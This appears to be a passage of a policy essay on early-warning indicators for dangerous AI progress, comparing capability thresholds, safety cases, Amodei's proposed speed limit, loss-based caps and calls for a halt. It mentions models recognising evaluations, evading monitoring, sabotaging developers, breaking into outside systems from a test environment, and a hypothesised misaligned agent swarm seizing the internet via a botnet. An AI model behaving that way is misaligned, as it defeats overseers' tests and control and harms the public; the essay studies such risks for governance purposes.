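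Anthropic has been the main exception. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood was sceptical of this forecast. In November 2026, a few months before the forecast period ended, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing its researchers.

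A planner could correct for the usual error by preparing for earlier dates than experts give, but nobody knows how much earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. They also report that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

A revised forecast can cut the expected warning time by more than the time that has passed since the previous forecast. Kwa's model gave about six years in February, while the AI Futures Project's forecast gave about one year in November. The two forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but a company that had planned a two-year security programme around the first would have been a year late under the second.

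The November revision also added little evidence of its own. It relied mainly on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, published five days earlier, so a company shouldn't count the two as separate warnings. Experts can still disagree about the same evidence. Davidson thought METR's report was a strong reason to expect automated research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect that research to accelerate until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still limit research to several times today's pace.

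### Training compute

Kaplan argues that the computing power used to train a model is now a poor guide to its ability. It was once the obvious indicator to watch because it is easy to count, and California's Senate Bill 53 still treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that, and better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs.

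In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient, so a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold, algorithms improve 27-fold in a year, and the same model would need less than 4 × 10^24. A fixed compute limit therefore misses more models each year, and the number it misses grows faster when research speeds up.

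Outsiders also have trouble estimating training compute. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high, so they would have caused false alarms about training runs, while a compute limit would still have missed the dangerous abilities.

Compute is still a useful indicator of how much research a company could automate. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company's stock of chips limits how many AI researchers it can run at once. Companies order chips and data centres well before they use them, perhaps by a year or more, so orders can give early warning of this capacity. They don't show whether the company's models are good enough to do the research.

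### What companies keep to themselves

Anthropic showed METR data for METR's study of the company's acceleration, but other outsiders saw only part of it. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of AI's speed-up and forecasts for a future model, all of which would help with early warning.

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Readers can see that progress sped up, but they can't check the reasoning they would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

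An indicator can be leading for a company but lagging for everyone else. OpenAI had privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, but when the loss began to fall faster in February 2026, the public didn't learn of the change for nine months. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each published a loss curve, giving up some secrecy. Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, because a company that shares such measures when others don't may help its competitors and attract regulators.

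The indicators below rank higher if they give months of warning of a specific change. A lead time is "measured" if someone has observed it at least once, "extrapolated" if it assumes a measured trend will continue, and a "guess" if neither applies.

| Rank | Indicator | What it precedes | Lead time | How it misleads | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research done by AI inside companies | Faster progress in every ability | Four months before Anthropic's declaration (measured, one case) | Staff exaggerate, and more code isn't always more research | The company; outsiders when it publishes |
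| 2 | Pretraining loss, read beside a capability index | A stronger finished model | Weeks or months (guess) | Missed reasoning models; may exaggerate the 2026 acceleration | The company; two have published curves |
| 3 | Tests of research judgement | Replacement of human researchers | Months (guess) | Results depend heavily on the task and the human standard | Outside testers for released models; companies for all |
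| 4 | Time horizons | Long work without supervision | About seven months from one-week to four-week tasks (extrapolated) | Tests run out of hard tasks and exaggerate real usefulness | Evaluators and the public |
| 5 | Orders for chips and training compute | More room to run AI researchers | A year or more for orders (guess) | Ignores better algorithms | Partly public, with large errors |
| 6 | Expert forecasts | Full automation of AI research | About a year, on the November 2026 forecast (guess) | Dates move by years and often rest on the measures above | Everyone |
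| 7 | Precursor circuits | A single known skill | The last sixth or so of the time to emergence (measured, small models) | Nobody has identified circuits for autonomy | The company |
| 8 | Frequency of near misses | Possibly a serious incident | Unknown | Depends on the number of tests, precautions and disclosures | The company; outsiders when it discloses |

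## What would improve on thresholds or replace them?

The best indicator so far gave about four months' warning of Anthropic's declaration, and it has done so only once. Some people who accept that record would improve capability thresholds, while others would rely on measures that don't require advance warning.

### Earlier thresholds that every developer shares

A threshold fixed in advance lets outsiders check whether a company kept its word. Supporters of thresholds argue that the existing ones are too high, too vague or too different from each other, and that companies could fix these problems. Anthropic has acknowledged that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, and Apollo's precursors could be used to set more closely spaced thresholds.

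*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about a hypothetical project in which the US government runs advanced AI development itself, but one of its ideas would suit companies too: the level at which staff must report an ability should be well below the level at which work must pause. Reports also have to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is CRITIC, a US channel for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

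Stricter thresholds at one company do little if its rivals keep looser ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with companies free to be stricter. They argue that a company can now adopt a loose threshold while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which pressures them to loosen theirs.

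For automated AI research, they looked for a level that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all implicitly accepted. Anthropic's threshold is two years' progress in one, which is 12 months more than normal. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the old pace for several months. If "several" means three, that is 15 months' progress in three months, which is also 12 months more than normal. Producing the gain in less time takes greater ability, so Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version as the common floor:

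r ÷ r₀ ≥ 5, over at least three months

Here r is the rate at which a company's best score on a capability index is rising, and r₀ is that rate in a fixed earlier period. If the earlier period moved forward each year, r₀ would rise as progress accelerated, and the alarm might never sound.

They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on the index 134 days earlier. The increase works out to 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to trigger the rule.

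A floor that every company has already accepted is bound to trigger late. This one probably would not have triggered in November either, when METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier rate. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is backward-looking, because a model's gain in ability happens before that model can help with research.

Lowering the multiple to 2.5 would have triggered an alarm in April, seven months before Anthropic's declaration. Anthropic attributed the jump in April to human work, so on its account the alarm would have been false. Anterola and colleagues reasonably reply that faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to prepare for every other danger, so it may justify extra precautions anyway.

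Their method works less well in other domains. In cybersecurity, a floor could be based on AISI's 32-step range, because outsiders can verify that a model completed the whole attack. For biological weapons, they found no test that covers the whole process, has outside validation and is still hard enough. They propose no floor for sabotage.

Better thresholds give enough warning only if a company can tell how capable its model is and has time to build safeguards before models reach the dangerous level. Anthropic has come to doubt the first condition. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick tests can no longer show that a model is safe but don't show that it is dangerous either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question for biology, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

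### Showing that a system is safe

If tests can't detect danger in time, developers could instead be required to show that their systems are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Threshold policies usually let work continue while the evidence is unclear. A strict safety-case rule would stop it, so nobody would have to predict when the danger will arrive.

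Besides calling for safety cases during reinforcement learning, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This would combine safety cases with thresholds, since developers would have to make a new safety argument at each threshold.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a weaker version of a safety case. They explain why the company decided to continue, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop if a report's conclusion is worrying. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe what Anthropic gave up in exchange for the reports. The old policy implied a promise to pause. It also had a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. For automated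 research, the new policy replaced this requirement, which was close to a safety case, with a recommendation to the whole industry.

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious, and it won't have the same effect if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high while justifying deployment. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Some people have complained that Anthropic let the pause commitment seem firmer than it was. The first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but the second let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

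Their overall view nevertheless became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and a company that leaves in place a promise it doesn't intend to honour has a reason to argue that its models haven't reached the threshold. Anthropic gave the same reason for the change. The point is fair, but it concerns honesty more than warning. An honest report creates warning time only if somebody acts on it, and the new policy lets Anthropic decide whether to act. Anthropic is also "grading its own homework", as GovAI puts it, unless a model is very capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report on it, in which case the policy requires outside review.

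Even a binding safety case would depend on the same tests as thresholds, and models can sometimes recognise those tests. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because of what people learned after the release, which a safety case written beforehand couldn't include. A safety case must also stay true until the next one is due. A company that writes one every three months needs to know that danger won't arrive within three months, though it doesn't need to know when danger will arrive.

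### A speed limit

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow progress until safety work can keep up. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying. He thinks a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them.

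That essay also gives an unusually specific estimate of warning time. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Counting from September 2026, the period of danger would begin between March and September 2027. A company that started work in September 2026 on a safeguard that takes seven months would finish in April 2027, which could be too late.

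In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the idea into five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Finally, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up.

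These principles would close some of the gaps in today's policies, particularly the months when a company can use a new model before any full assessment is due. Embedded evaluators could notice an acceleration as it happened instead of waiting for a report. They would also need a right to publish, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Amodei suggests that the law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, although safety and security teams can use the model at once. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least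 January. The 14-day wait and the pretraining delay slow research inside the company, whereas the pause in releases that Amodei announced at the same time does not.

A fixed wait has a useful property, which is that it matters more as progress speeds up. The table shows the days from one generation of models to the next, on the generous assumption that all work on the next model stops during the wait:

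| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 134 | 180 | 210 |
| 28 | 42 | 88 | 118 |
| 7 | 21 | 67 | 97 |

When each generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI research ever produced a new generation every week, the same wait would triple the time each one takes. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait.

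METR needs roughly 14 days to measure a time horizon, so a 14-day wait could cover a test but would leave little time to respond to the result. Even 90 days is less than half the time Anthropic needed for its ASL-3 protections. A speed limit would therefore be enough only if existing safeguards mostly work and evaluators mainly need time to check them, or if an agency would extend the wait when evaluators found a problem.

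Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Legislation would partly address this objection, but the 14-day wait is still an experiment that Anthropic can end when it likes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. But he thinks Anthropic's best safety practices are still badly inadequate, so encouraging rivals to match them isn't worth the racing that comes with it.

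### What would the speedometer measure?

A waiting period requires someone to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. A company could also avoid triggering it by making a series of improvements that are each too small to count. The waiting period therefore needs a measure of progress, and the leading candidate is pretraining loss.

OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes the proposal and his response.

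Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Companies could also change how they train to make their loss look worse, with almost no downside. A limit on loss would also give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

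*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss, which is an average of −ln p, would be infinite on any text with a Z in it. An auditor would catch that trick, but might disagree with the company about whether a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating.

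They worry more about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Suppose a cap on loss lasts six months while algorithms improve 27-fold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example of doubled progress. As soon as the cap ends, the company could train a model with 5.2 times the effective compute, even without extra chips. That one step would use up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

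Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good, and that regulators might lift the limit only gradually. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well, which would shrink the overhang but require much closer inspection of researchers' work.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would watch a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants to know how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company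 divides its computing power.

Computing power is probably the hardest of these to misreport, because buying and running chips produces purchase orders and electricity bills. But the label on a job is easier to change than the number of chips it uses, and during METR's study Anthropic dropped a planned check of how computing power was divided among jobs. Evaluators would need a legal right to the data.

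### Stopping now

Others think approaching an unknown danger more slowly is still reckless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge. Häggström also calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system nobody can stop, Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total.

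The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that non-profits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders.

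The argument for a halt is strongest where response time is unknown. A company that needs seven months to build a safeguard can at least try to get seven months' warning. Nobody knows how long it would take to invent a reliable safeguard against loss of control, so nobody can choose a threshold that leaves enough time. A halt avoids this problem if it comes before the danger and the models already in use are safe.

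Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever competitors do. His moral claim is powerful, but one company's stop may not prevent the catastrophe if a rival soon reaches the same point with fewer precautions.

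The ban the Future of Life Institute wants would apply to everyone, which answers the objection about rivals but makes enforcement the main difficulty. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic had itself suggested global coordination to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted the suggestion was sincere.

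Unlike a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, a halt on AI training would get harder to verify as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover algorithm research too, or inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

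### Relying on slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful applications, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

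Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a test score is a poor warning because it measures a model's ability rather than its power. In their view, a model becomes dangerous through the access and authority people give it, both of which people can see and control. They expect the world to adopt AI slowly enough to give a long warning, and they think society should use that time to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from harm of any kind. For example, email filters can stop phishing messages whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that creates single points of failure.

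Some of the 2026 evidence is consistent with the case for resilience. Staff at OpenAI and Google used AI successfully on much shorter tasks than benchmarks would suggest. AI has also helped defenders as well as attackers. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models to find many of them. Resilience also helps against dangers that no test covers, and little is wasted if an alarm is false, since better security is useful anyway.

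But the companies that build AI adopt it fastest, as OpenAI's growing use of models for its own coding shows. A feedback loop in AI research needs adoption by only a few companies, so it could begin while hospitals and banks are still planning how to use AI. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so from a test environment with a faulty internet connection, which didn't depend on anyone adopting them. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect long warning of harms that depend on wide use, but a weak reason to expect it for sabotage or automated research.

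### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research can keep accelerating inside a company with a limited supply of chips. If that limit holds research to a few times today's pace, months of warning remain plausible and better thresholds might be enough. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, a buffer chosen this year may last only weeks next year, which strengthens the case for a speed limit or a halt. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

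They also disagree about whether anyone can show that a capable model won't sabotage its developers. If researchers found a test that models couldn't recognise, or could reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, safety cases would become practical. Without such a method, a strict safety-case rule would have the same effect as a halt, because no developer could satisfy it.

A company that stops delays the frontier only until its rivals catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart, and usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If he is right, one company's halt would delay the frontier by a few months at most, and an American halt would usually delay it by no more than a year. A longer delay requires an agreement that inspectors can verify, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could detect algorithmic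 research as reliably as they can count chips.
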